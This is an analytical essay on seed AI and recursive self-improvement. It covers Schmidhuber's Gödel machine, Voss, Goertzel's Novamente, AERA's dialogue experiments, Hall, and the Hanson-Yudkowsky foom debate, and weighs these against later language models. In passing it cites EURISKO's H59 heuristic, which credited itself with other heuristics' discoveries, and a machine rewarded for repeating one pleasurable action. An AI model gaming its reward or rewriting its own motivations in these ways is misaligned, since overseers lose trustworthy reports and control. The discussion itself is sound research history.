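Here *u* is the net utility the machine can expect from then on. If the last line has this form and enough time remains, the machine waits until *t* and hands control to the new code. The new code can replace the solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, though the machine must first prove that a new utility function is better by the standard of the old one.

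A rule like EURISKO's H59, which added its own name to other heuristics' discoveries, would pass this test only if the utility axioms rewarded it, as they might if the builder chose them badly. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever. In such an environment, the machine may delete its proof searcher because it no longer needs it.

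### What the proof guarantees

Not switching means keeping the old program while the search continues, so the value of not switching includes the value of any better rewrites the search would find later.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A machine will run for another million steps, and its solver earns one unit of reward every 100 steps. The searcher has found program A, which would earn one unit every 50 steps. Another 100,000 steps of searching would find program B, the best one available, which would earn one unit every 40 steps. Installing either program takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine neither earns reward nor searches.

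| What the machine does | Where the reward comes from | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 1,000,000 steps at 1 per 100 | 10,000 |
| Installs a version of A that deletes the searcher | 990,000 steps at 1 per 50 | 19,800 |
| Waits for B | 100,000 steps at 1 per 100, then 890,000 at 1 per 40 | 23,250 |
| Installs a version of A that keeps the searcher, then B | 100,000 steps at 1 per 50, then 880,000 at 1 per 40 | 24,000 |

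A greedy machine would compare A only with its current solver and accept either version. A Gödel machine would accept the version that keeps the searcher but reject the one that deletes it, because waiting for B is worth more.

According to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The rewrite is therefore optimal relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher that the builder chose. It may not be the best possible program, and it could be a mistake if the axioms are consistent but wrong about the world. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself.

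The example leaves out the proof, which is the hard part. To accept A, the machine has to prove that nothing it might find by waiting would make up for the delay, usually without knowing what it will find. Some improvements avoid this difficulty, such as Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The faster machine can do everything the slower one could, only sooner, so the proof doesn't need to calculate the value of either choice. But this is the same kind of gain that Yampolskiy's self-applied optimiser makes before it stops improving.

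### How much the axioms contain

The Gödel machine begins with one of the three kinds of knowledge that a self-improving system might need, a complete model of itself. Axioms describing its hardware and initial state provide this model, whereas EURISKO had descriptions of only about half its own functions. A Gödel machine would replace EQUAL with EQ only where it could prove that the change was safe and useful. But it begins with no programming expertise, and its self-model doesn't identify which parts of its program to change, so it has to work that out by searching for proofs.

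It also needs some knowledge of the world. Suppose program A earns more because it exploits a weekly pattern in prices, and the machine has observed this pattern for fifty weeks. The machine can use these observations as facts about the past, but to prove that A will earn more next year, it also needs an axiom that connects the past with the future. Without one, it can't prove that A is better, so it ignores A.

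Schmidhuber suggests several axioms that could make this connection. A very weak one is that the world follows some computable probability distribution. Stronger ones are that worlds which take a lot of computing to simulate are unlikely, or that the current input always reveals the full state of the environment. Stronger assumptions can make the proofs shorter. In one of his examples, the initial solver begins with a very long set-up phase, but the best action in the machine's environment is to press a lever repeatedly. If simple axioms describe this environment, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing.

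Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, however strong its axioms. One of these could be that a particular rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This seems too quick, because programmers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but not proved to be improvements. A Gödel machine can run tests too, and Schmidhuber expects it to rewrite its solver to do experiments when it can prove that they are worth the resources they use, on average. But that proof depends on axioms about the experiments' likely results.

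Time is probably a worse obstacle than Gödel's theorem. Under a rule Schmidhuber proposes, the searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length, giving longer programs less. If the programs use ten different instructions, each extra instruction can cut a program's share by a factor of ten. As an invented example, suppose the program the machine needs has 20 instructions and would take 1,000 steps to run by itself. The search then takes roughly 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. If the builder adds a useful theorem as an extra axiom that shortens the program to 12 instructions, the search takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or twelve days.

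Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems a builder should add as axioms so that a practical machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Lenat had faced much the same question with Cyc. As in Dendral, each piece of added knowledge replaces a vast amount of search.

Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with brute-force methods, which are guaranteed to find a better program if one exists but aren't feasible in practice. He contrasts them with systems that would use some scientific competence to engineer and test their own replacements. EURISKO's discovery of the bug in EQUAL shows one advantage of testing, because a machine that reasoned from the Interlisp manual would have missed it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system built on language models, keeps the Gödel machine's self-rewriting but replaces its proofs with tests.

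### Voss's general learner

Voss wanted a core that could learn almost any subject from experience. He argued that if such a learner is possible, much of the work that goes into huge hand-made databases is wasted, because the learner could acquire most of their contents by itself and keep them up to date. He divided the development of a seed AI into two phases. In the first, programmers code the basic skills the system uses to acquire a large amount of specific knowledge. In the second, the system understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately.

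Voss accepted that designing a system to be general can make it worse at a specific task. He thought Deep Blue wouldn't have become chess champion if its designers had also built it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. His argument against databases also depends on having a learner that already works. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a system with very little knowledge learns too slowly to make useful progress, and Voss could answer that objection only by building such a system.

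He planned to start with roughly the learning ability of a higher animal or a young child, leaving language and formal logic until later. He reasoned that evolution seemed to have needed only modest changes to get from animals to people. The prototype ran on an ordinary PC and interacted with a two-dimensional virtual world. It stored everything it learned as patterns in one network, which reorganised itself as new data arrived. One planned test was a security monitor that would learn what a building normally looks like, then distinguish the minor disturbances it had been shown from anything unfamiliar.

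The prototype started with few facts, but its designers had built in adjustable feature extractors, rules for matching and grouping similar patterns, a way of deleting unimportant patterns, and a mechanism for learning from reward. These parts include assumptions about which patterns are worth noticing. The planned tests all belonged to Voss's first phase. Leaving out language made that phase easier, but a system that can't read can't use what people have written about designing AI, which would be very useful in the second phase.

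### Novamente and the argument on SL4

Ben Goertzel explained why the smallest possible core wouldn't work. In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002), he wrote that AI would take just a few hundred lines of code, but only with practically unlimited memory and computing power. A "metaprogram" would search every program up to some enormous size for a simple one that would probably have achieved the system's goals in the past. That program would run the system until the metaprogram found a better one.

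Goertzel thought a practical system should keep the division between a program and a metaprogram that changes it. But the metaprogram needs something much better than exhaustive search, and the program has to be good enough from the start to generate data worth learning from. His own system, Novamente, therefore had many components, including ones for probabilistic inference, allocating attention, finding patterns in data, processing language and learning procedures (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007, in *Artificial General Intelligence*). It was small only in that it was supposed to learn most of its knowledge.

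Goertzel expected the system to modify itself more deeply over time. At first it would mostly change its own state to achieve its goals better. Then "schema learning", the part that learns procedures, would begin to change how the system thought. Rewriting its source code would come last and have the greatest effect.

Goertzel also expected Novamente to pick up ways of thinking from people by solving problems with them, without anyone stating those ways explicitly. On the SL4 mailing list in June 2002, Yudkowsky asked what algorithm would absorb "abstract thought-patterns" from a record of what people had said. Goertzel answered that schema learning would do it, with suitable parameter settings. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work.

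Goertzel said he had a fairly detailed understanding of how it could work, and gave mathematics and programming as examples. Textbooks explain very little about which proof strategies suit which problems, so students learn this by reading proofs and asking questions. Programmers learn largely from other people's code and from experienced colleagues, and he thought they would learn far more slowly without either. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people learn thought-patterns from each other at all.

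Goertzel seems to be right about people, but his examples don't show that schema learning could do the same, which was what Yudkowsky had asked. Two months earlier, in *Patterns and intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) had distinguished generic processes from general ones. Evolution, tree search and neural networks are generic because anyone can apply them to any problem, but he thought they usually solve only a tiny fraction of special cases. A mechanism that can represent any procedure may still be very bad at finding the right one. EURISKO's weak methods had this weakness, and so does the Gödel machine's proof search.

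They also disagreed about whether an AI would understand source code or human language first. Yudkowsky expected code to come first by a wide margin, because an AI can experiment with code quickly and with few resources, can understand it without knowing about an outside world, and is free to find its own solutions. Goertzel thought code was harder because it takes more complicated reasoning. He pointed out that people rarely say, for example, that each man owns a dog for which each girl has her own pet name, but programs are full of similar constructions.

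EURISKO's failures with ordinary Lisp give Goertzel some support, because they happened even though experiments were easy to run. The order would also affect the speed of any takeoff. In Goertzel's order, the AI could understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite itself. Goertzel suggested that Yudkowsky's route, if it worked first, would leave a smaller gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence, and Yudkowsky agreed.

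### AERA

The best experimental results for a small core come from AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes how AERA starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers and learns the rest while working. Schmidhuber was a co-author, but AERA doesn't prove that its changes are improvements. Yampolskiy reports that Nivel and Thórisson considered experiment the only tractable way for a system to program itself.

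AERA's knowledge consists mostly of small programs called models. A model links two patterns, so that when AERA observes the first, it predicts the second. AERA can also use a model backwards, so that when the second pattern is a goal, the first becomes a subgoal. A chain of such steps ends in a command, such as one to move a hand. Thousands of models can run at once, and AERA gives the most computing time to those that look most useful for its current goals.

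AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal without having predicted that it would. It searches its recent inputs, removes those that existing models already explain, and treats each remaining input as a possible cause of the unexpected result. The only justification is that the input came before the result, and Nivel and colleagues call this guessing rather than proving. AERA then replaces the specific values in the guess with variables, connects them with simple linear equations where it can, and starts using the new model.

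Most of these guesses are likely to be wrong, so AERA scores each model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

The extra 1 lowers the score most for models that have made few predictions. A model that has made one prediction and got it right scores 0.5, while one that has been right 99 times out of 99 scores 0.99. If a model's score falls below one threshold, AERA stops acting on the model's predictions but keeps checking them, so the score can recover. If the score falls below a second threshold, AERA deletes the model.

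AERA also learns when to apply a model. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system learning which buses go to Reykjavik University. It sees two yellow number 19 buses arrive there, with different licence plates, and forms the condition "yellow, number 19, any plate". Then a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 don't go there, so it forms a second condition that rules out yellow buses of any number, with the first condition as an exception. If plates don't matter, the conditions that mention a particular plate are eventually outcompeted and disappear.

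### The dialogue experiments

To test AERA, Nivel and colleagues had a system called S1 watch two people talk in a virtual version of a video call. Motion sensors tracked the speakers' heads and arms, and each person saw the other as an animated figure across a table of objects. S1 then had to take either person's place in the conversation.

In the first experiment, one person asked the other to move coloured cubes and spheres, pointing and giving instructions such as "put it there". S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or roughly 17 turns, and then made no errors in either role. It had learned to connect "there" with pointing and "it" with the object under discussion. It had also learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person.

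The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper and a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 received no grammar. After about 20 hours of observation it could ask and answer questions in correctly ordered sentences, look and point at the right things, and take turns without long pauses, again with no mistakes. This took 480 times as much observation as the first experiment. One comparison can't show how learning time grows, but a steep rise would be a problem for a system meant to learn many subjects.

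The results are impressive for a program that learned by watching, but its designers supplied more than the word "seed" suggests. In the first experiment, they gave S1:

- the commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing
- models of what these commands do, such as how grabbing links an object to the hand
- categories for its inputs, including object type, colour and each speaker's role
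- top-level goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, and models that told it when it had succeeded (the interviewer says "thank you" or asks a new question).

For the recycling interview, S1's designers added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. Separate software recognised the words and analysed the tone of voice, and the motion tracking labelled each part of the body, so S1 didn't have to find words in sound or hands in a picture. It learned how to combine elements that its designers had already identified. S1 had to conduct the interview as people had done, which it could do without knowing what a greenhouse gas is.

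Nivel and colleagues assume that no system can build itself completely from scratch, so every system needs some "innate" knowledge. They don't let AERA rewrite its motivations, because they want it to stay within the limits they set. The algorithms that run models, check predictions and extract new patterns are also fixed. EURISKO's H59 is a good reason to protect at least the motivations.

It is therefore debatable whether AERA's self-improvement is recursive. Better models improve its plans, and better plans direct its attention to more relevant events, from which it learns better models. This is a feedback loop, but it is close to what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement, since the algorithm that makes the models stays the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) draws a similar line between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and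 open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. AERA is closer to the first. It can also record and model its own operation. Its designers hoped it would use this ability to manage its resources and compile routine chains of models into faster code, but S1 didn't use it for these purposes in the experiments.

Both experiments tested whether S1 could learn a task. A test of recursive self-improvement would measure whether learning one task made S1 faster at learning the next, ideally a very different one.

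### Hall on the size of the core

Hall called the threshold for unlimited self-improvement "universality", after the universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. A simple machine can be universal in that sense, so by analogy the core of a self-improving mind might also be small. Hall thought the core might need comparatively little code, as Turing had implied, but that writing it took a cleverness no one had yet shown.

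He considered a strong argument that no such core exists. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations of its experience over others. AERA, for example, prefers causes that come just before their effects. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, and makes the learner more likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. A weak bias avoids this but is useless on all but small problems. So any learner fast enough to be useful should have limits that it can't overcome by learning.

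Evolution is a counterexample of sorts. Like AM, it searches for changes to a structure, and each more complicated result leaves a larger space of changes to search. Hall points out that by this reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must keep reducing the search as organisms become more complex. He quotes McCarthy, who was puzzled by how genes can represent such varied animals so that small genetic changes produce interesting differences. Lenat had reached a similar conclusion about slots and Lisp, which suggests that a small core would need a very good representation. But evolution also had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms in which changes could be tested.

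Human origins suggest that a small change to a learner can matter a great deal. People have nearly the same genes as chimpanzees, yet people live all over the planet and chimpanzees are endangered. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but by Hall's account their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He concludes that modern humans gained a general-purpose learning ability that the others lacked. Voss had used the same closeness to animals to argue that reaching animal-level learning is most of the work. If Hall is right, the small step after that is the one that matters, and an animal-level prototype could succeed at everything Voss planned without showing how to build the general-purpose ability.

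Hall answers the argument from bias mainly by pointing to the scientific community. Individual scientists often have the wrong bias and can't see past it, but a community contains many biases, and eventually someone has one that fits. He mentions Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall therefore expected unlimited self-improvement to need a community of AIs, since a single mind might get stuck even with unlimited time and memory.

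Speed wouldn't necessarily change this. Hall expected hardware to become about a thousand times faster in the ten years after the first human-level AI. The same software could then read a book with full comprehension in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. But he asked whether a sped-up AI of average intelligence would improve itself or "simply get a lot of work done". He guessed that the average person may be just below the threshold for self-improvement, since research seems to take an IQ of about 140. This is weak evidence because, as Hall says, IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

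Hall estimates that scientists and engineers make up about 1% of the population, which would be three million people in a country of 300 million. By a rough calculation, one AI working a thousand times as fast as a scientist would add only about 0.03% to their total hours of work. This figure understates what the AI could contribute, for two reasons. A thousand years of continuous thought could produce long chains of ideas that a thousand people couldn't produce in one year. The AI could also read everything the community publishes, so it wouldn't have to rediscover what others already know. However, many experiments would take the AI as long as they take anyone else.

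The distinction between a core and a community also becomes less clear once people can copy the core. Hall says that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community, so a single project could in principle have its own community. But by his own argument, thousands of identical copies wouldn't be enough, because they would share one bias and tend to get stuck in the same place. The project would need copies that think differently.

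## The 2008 debate over architecture and content

Hall expected unlimited self-improvement to require a community of minds. The following year, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on their shared blog whether a single AI could do it. Yudkowsky expected that one AI would at some point improve itself so quickly, in weeks or hours rather than years, that it would leave the rest of the world far behind, which both men called a "foom". Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and some later exchanges.

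Much of the debate was about economic growth, brain emulation and how to make AI safe. The part about architecture and content began as a disagreement about Lenat.

### Hanson's case for content

Yudkowsky had written that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc. Hanson objected that Lenat had a theory about why EURISKO stopped, and that Yudkowsky ought to say what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky answered with a list of five of his own essays. Hanson then defended Lenat in a post called "I Heart Cyc". With some steps filled in from his other posts, the argument is:

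1. AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.
2. Useful content is expensive, and people build it up from many small pieces.
3. A project with a better architecture therefore gets only a limited lead over projects with more content.
4. So a foom driven by architecture is less likely.

The first premise comes from Lenat, who wrote EURISKO. Hanson thought that anyone who admired the program as much as Yudkowsky did should seriously consider the lesson Lenat took from it. That's a fair request, but Lenat had already drawn two other lessons from the same runs.

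Hanson also quotes a 1993 statement by Lenat and his Cyc collaborator R. V. Guha. They called content the "bottleneck or chokepoint" in achieving AI, and said researchers could get only so far by adjusting "empty AIR", meaning architecture, implementation and representation. The Cyc team changed its code only when the existing version couldn't handle some new assertion or behaviour. However, Cyc's move from frames to logic suggests that a lack of content wasn't the only thing holding it back.

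Hanson used "content" to mean anything within an architecture that helps it direct its attention well, including both facts like "Paris is the capital of France" and a baby's inborn expectations about which patterns matter. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some of this, but thought it could start with much less than a baby has, mostly procedures for updating beliefs on evidence and reasoning about causes. Hanson was happy to include those procedures, but doubted they would get an AI very far unless it could also inherit large parts of what people had already learned.

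Hanson's main example for the second and third premises was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without having become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson argued that the team fell short because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

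Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. He thought the outcome might have been different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. This is a good but limited answer. Engelbart's failure shows that a small team can have the right ideas and still not pull ahead, but his tools left all the inventing to people, so it doesn't show what would happen with a tool that could invent things itself.

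In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Cities work well by getting a great many details right, so nobody expects someone to discover a theory of cities so powerful that one new city outgrows all the others. He thought minds were similar. The dispute is mostly about whether they are, so the comparison explains his view more than it supports it.

### The missing insight

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO was in one sense more recursive than people or natural selection, but that it stopped because its changes were blind or followed simple rules, and each improvement led to too few others. He said it lacked "insight", meaning knowledge about the structure of a search space that lets a mind skip most of the search.

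Chess illustrates the difference. The commenter Michael Vassar had observed that people's chess rank seems to rise roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, while a search program usually needs exponentially more time to climb the same ranks. Yudkowsky found this natural because Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves, whereas Kasparov searched regularities he had learned to see in it.

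By this definition, insight is a kind of knowledge. Hanson could have accepted the diagnosis, because his "content" includes anything that tells a system where to look. They disagreed over how much of a mind's power comes from a few large insights and how much from many small ones. Hanson thought insights came in all sizes, a few large and most small, and that the record of AI gave little reason to count on more large ones soon. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. He was right, but the kind of foom he described depends on the answer to both being yes.

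Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007), one of the essays he had listed in reply to Hanson, makes his case against stored facts at more length. It is a parable about a world where people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators use a giant table of sums, which experts type in by hand for numbers from zero to a hundred, so entering "two hundred plus two hundred" produces an error message. The people who want better calculators don't try to find out what addition is. Some want to add more facts to the table, while others want a machine that learns sums by watching apples or reading the Web, a neural network that nobody has to understand, or just a bigger computer.

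A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 100 has 10,201 entries, and one that goes up to 1,000 has about a million. A child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can add numbers of any length.

The companion essay *Truly Part Of You* turns the point into a test of whether you could regenerate a piece of your knowledge if someone deleted it. The calculators fail because a person would have to type the sum in again, and nearly everything in Cyc fails too.

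This is a strong objection to treating Cyc as a mind, but Yudkowsky chose a subject in which every fact follows from a short rule. Someone who forgot that Paris is the capital of France could not work it out by reasoning, because it depends on history. They would have to look it up, as Cyc's typists would. Chemistry is somewhere in between, since Dendral needed a measurement as well as its rules. The parable therefore shows that a system with the right procedure can do without a table of sums, but it leaves open how much other knowledge can be derived from rules.

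In the comments on "I Heart Cyc", Yudkowsky proposed another test: replace all the English names in a program with random symbols and see what it can still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well. He allowed that Cyc might really understand the word "four", but called nearly all the rest "fake knowledge". Hanson replied that you couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word you heard or spoke with a random symbol, so this was a terrible way to test the knowledge that conversation uses.

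Another commenter gave a better answer, which was that enough connected statements may have only one sensible interpretation, even after their names are scrambled. "The cat is on the mat" could mean almost anything by itself once the names are gone. But if the scrambled symbol for "cat" also appears in statements about pupils, and the symbol for "pupils" appears in statements about eyes and light, fewer things in the world fit all of them. Finding the right interpretation could take an enormous amount of computing, and Cyc had no procedure for attempting it.

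### Apes, people and culture

In his other main argument, Yudkowsky, like Hall, compared people with chimpanzees and concluded that a fairly small change in design can make an enormous difference. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Yet you can't explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, though you might train one to hold up the right signs in order.

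He also used this history to argue that the search for better brains hadn't reached diminishing returns by the time evolution produced humans. Natural selection works at roughly constant strength and has no insight. If better brains had become steadily harder to find, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, and they didn't. Building a human brain also doesn't take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's.

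Yudkowsky admitted that the gap between chimpanzees and humans only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because five million years is long enough for many separate changes to add up. Hanson said he couldn't see why it followed that improvements beyond the human level would be easy. He wasn't persuaded by the visible flaws in human thinking, since anyone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a better car. He added that computers already did many things nobody could train a chimpanzee to do, so AI researchers had no obvious reason to reach the chimpanzee's abilities first.

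His fuller answer came in 2011, after the two had debated in person. He argued that culture set humans apart. Language made knowledge precise and portable, and people had more use for it than chimpanzees because they had free hands and ranged more widely. He thought culture has a threshold because it brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, and then the benefits accumulate. He considered chimpanzees' failure to hold even simple jobs in human society weak evidence about their brains, since most animals refuse to take orders, including those clever enough to understand them, and people have domesticated very few species.

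A small model, invented for illustration, shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation discovers *n* useful things and passes on a fraction *f* of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge then levels off at

*n*/(1 − *f*)

If each generation discovers an amount of knowledge *n*, and half of the stock survives each generation, the stock never exceeds 2*n*. At 90% survival the limit is 10*n*, and at 99% it is 100*n*. A species that remembers and explains things slightly better can therefore end up with ten times the knowledge, without being any better at discovering things.

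This supports Hanson, because nearly all the difference is in the content. It also supports Yudkowsky, because something about the brain had to change before *f* could rise, and giving chimpanzees a library wouldn't close the gap. The two accounts fit together quite well. A modest change in architecture may have mattered so much because it let people learn what others had already worked out.

### If content can be copied

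Hanson's first premise gives little support to his conclusion. If AI systems learn slowly because they know little, then a system should learn faster as it learns more, and that is the kind of feedback loop that could produce a foom. Lenat himself had drawn such a loop in his learning curves.

The second premise has a gap too, because content that takes great effort to produce can take very little to copy. A library of ten million books, each 100,000 words long, contains a trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly 23,000 years to finish it, while a program reading ten million words a second would need about 28 hours. These figures are made up, but the ratio isn't far-fetched. The need for content could therefore hardly slow down an AI that can read, even if it is the bottleneck for everyone who has to write that content.

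However, reading can't teach an AI what humans don't yet know, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had pointed out, or skills that nobody has put into words. In those cases, content could become the bottleneck again, even for an AI that reads very fast.

Copying also helps rivals. Yudkowsky noted that most critics of his scenario objected to its speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local. If every project can read the same library, AI as a whole may advance very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A single project would pull away only if its architecture let it learn from the library when the others couldn't.

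So the argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Hanson defended directly in 2011. He described the foom scenario as one in which a team finds an architecture so good that an AI starting with almost no knowledge knows more than the rest of the world within a few weeks. He thought insights of that size must be very rare. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Evidence like this makes a sudden lead unlikely in any given year but doesn't rule one out. Hanson himself counted three times when the growth of human capacities had suddenly sped up, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

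Another reason Yudkowsky expected a local foom was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time and each built further ideas on its own concept of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. This problem would arise even if they ran the same program, and it would be worse if they had different architectures, as nearly all the AI projects of 2008 did. He pointed out that nobody writing a new AI program could buy learned content and plug it in. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on a standard, after which sharing gets much easier.

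### Cyc or the open web

Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations, because he thought no other source came close to its size and integration. When a commenter questioned whether Cyc's entries were knowledge at all, he replied that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, because Cyc is more structured and easier to parse.

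One commenter said nobody could take this for granted, and another asked in some surprise whether an AI was supposed to skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, then Google Books and the open web. A third noted that Google had already collected much of the web and scanned a large share of published books, yet had shown little interest in Cyc. A fourth pointed out that no large AI project had ever built on Cyc's contents. Someone replied that perhaps no project had got far enough to need them.

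The commenter who doubted that Cyc held any knowledge used the game of Go as an example. People had written hundreds of books of Go problems that could turn a keen beginner into a strong amateur. In 2008, programmers who had all those books still couldn't write a program that played at that level. They could easily get the information, but they lacked a system that could learn from it.

Later AI systems learned directly from the web's messy text. Language models learn by guessing the next word, comparing the guess with the actual one and adjusting themselves slightly. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to parse it or explain its meaning first. Ordinary text is also far more plentiful. At a generous ten words each, Cyc's 30 million assertions come to about 300 million words, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly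 a thousand times as much. The amount of material turned out to matter more than its organisation, though Hanson was right that Cyc is better organised than the web.

Yudkowsky didn't foresee language models either. Two of the proposals that *Artificial Addition* presents as foolish together describe a language model fairly well: that a machine could learn what it needs by exploring the Web, and that people could train neural networks to do things without knowing how the networks do them.

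### How the claims have fared

The clearest result is that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson partly conceded this in 2011, when he wrote that Cyc still didn't learn fast and that Lenat might have collected too little content or the wrong content, or put it in the wrong format.

The first premise of Hanson's argument has also held up poorly, at least as a claim about how learning has to start. A language model starts training with random numbers instead of knowledge, and still learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning from text. Lenat's account implies that such a system should have had no hope of learning by reading. But the premise is partly right, because knowing a lot does seem to make learning faster, as Lenat said. The model needs far more text than any child hears, but once trained, it can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples.

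A reader had suggested another explanation in the comments on MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun I Heart CYC*, a later repost of the summary of Hanson's essay. People start with a set of instructions smaller than many existing programs and learn nearly everything they know. If existing architectures really were good enough, the reader argued, AIs probably learned slowly because their computers were too weak. This was a good guess, since neural networks were decades old when researchers began running much larger ones on graphics chips around 2012, and much of the progress since then has come from more computing power.

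Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which describes the next decade quite well. Yudkowsky had expected computing power to matter much less. His rough guess in 2008 was that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. He also mocked people who imagined hitting the problem of AI with "a really big rock", such as an enormous budget, instead of understanding it.

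Yudkowsky's defenders reply that hardware alone would have achieved little. They say it isn't clear what the researchers of 2008 would have done with a warehouse of modern chips, whereas the research papers of the following fifteen years would have let them make rapid progress even on their own machines. Nobody can run this experiment, but the point is reasonable, since a large body of human writing was already available in 2008 and no program could make much of it. But the most famous of those later papers would have been hard to write without large machines to test the ideas on.

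Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a more general lesson in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but general methods that can use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, work far better in the long run. In chess, massive search beat programs designed around human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

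Sutton's essay clearly counts against Cyc. It also poses a problem for Yudkowsky, who insisted that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, though he allowed that copying the brain or simulating evolution would work eventually. But Sutton was criticizing knowledge that researchers design into a system, and his argument doesn't make human knowledge dispensable. A language model uses a general method, and nearly everything it first learns comes from what people wrote. Hanson's claim in 2008 that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content" has held up well, even though he expected the content to arrive in a very different form.

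Language models do rather well on Yudkowsky's test of scrambled names. They receive each token as an arbitrary number. If someone shuffled all the numbers consistently before training, the model would learn just as much, because it relies entirely on how the tokens occur together. The commenter who thought that enough connected statements could determine their own meaning seems to have been largely right. Cyc lacked enough statements and a way to learn from the connections.

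The best evidence for doing without human content comes from Go. In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky argued that three days of self-play had made centuries of Go knowledge worthless, and that this fit his view much better than Hanson's. Hanson answered that it was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Like addition, Go has short rules and a program can generate unlimited experience of it, so in principle the program can regenerate everything people know about the game. StarCraft, which has hidden information and far more possible moves, was harder, and DeepMind's program for it started by imitating human players. How much a self-improving system can do without human content probably depends on how much of its subject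 it can practise and check by itself, and programming allows a good deal of both.

Hanson was right about standards for sharing. AI developers have largely settled on one architecture, the transformer, for text, images and sound, so an improvement to it tends to spread quickly. People routinely download a trained model and adapt it, and they have joined language models to vision models without retraining everything. Averaging the internal numbers of two models can combine some of their skills, but generally only if both began from the same partly trained model. Developers whose models have different starting points usually train from scratch or have one model learn from another's written output. Two models that have each formed a concept of an apple still can't simply swap those concepts, much as Yudkowsky said.

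Yudkowsky has also claimed some credit for his views on generality. He later wrote that Hanson hadn't expected anything like GPT-3, which had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued for. In 2008 Yudkowsky did predict that an AI with humanlike ability at a job such as biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. That prediction looks good now, but it was about breadth, and the posts don't clearly say that a simple architecture would be enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, which is very different from the careful design he once thought necessary.

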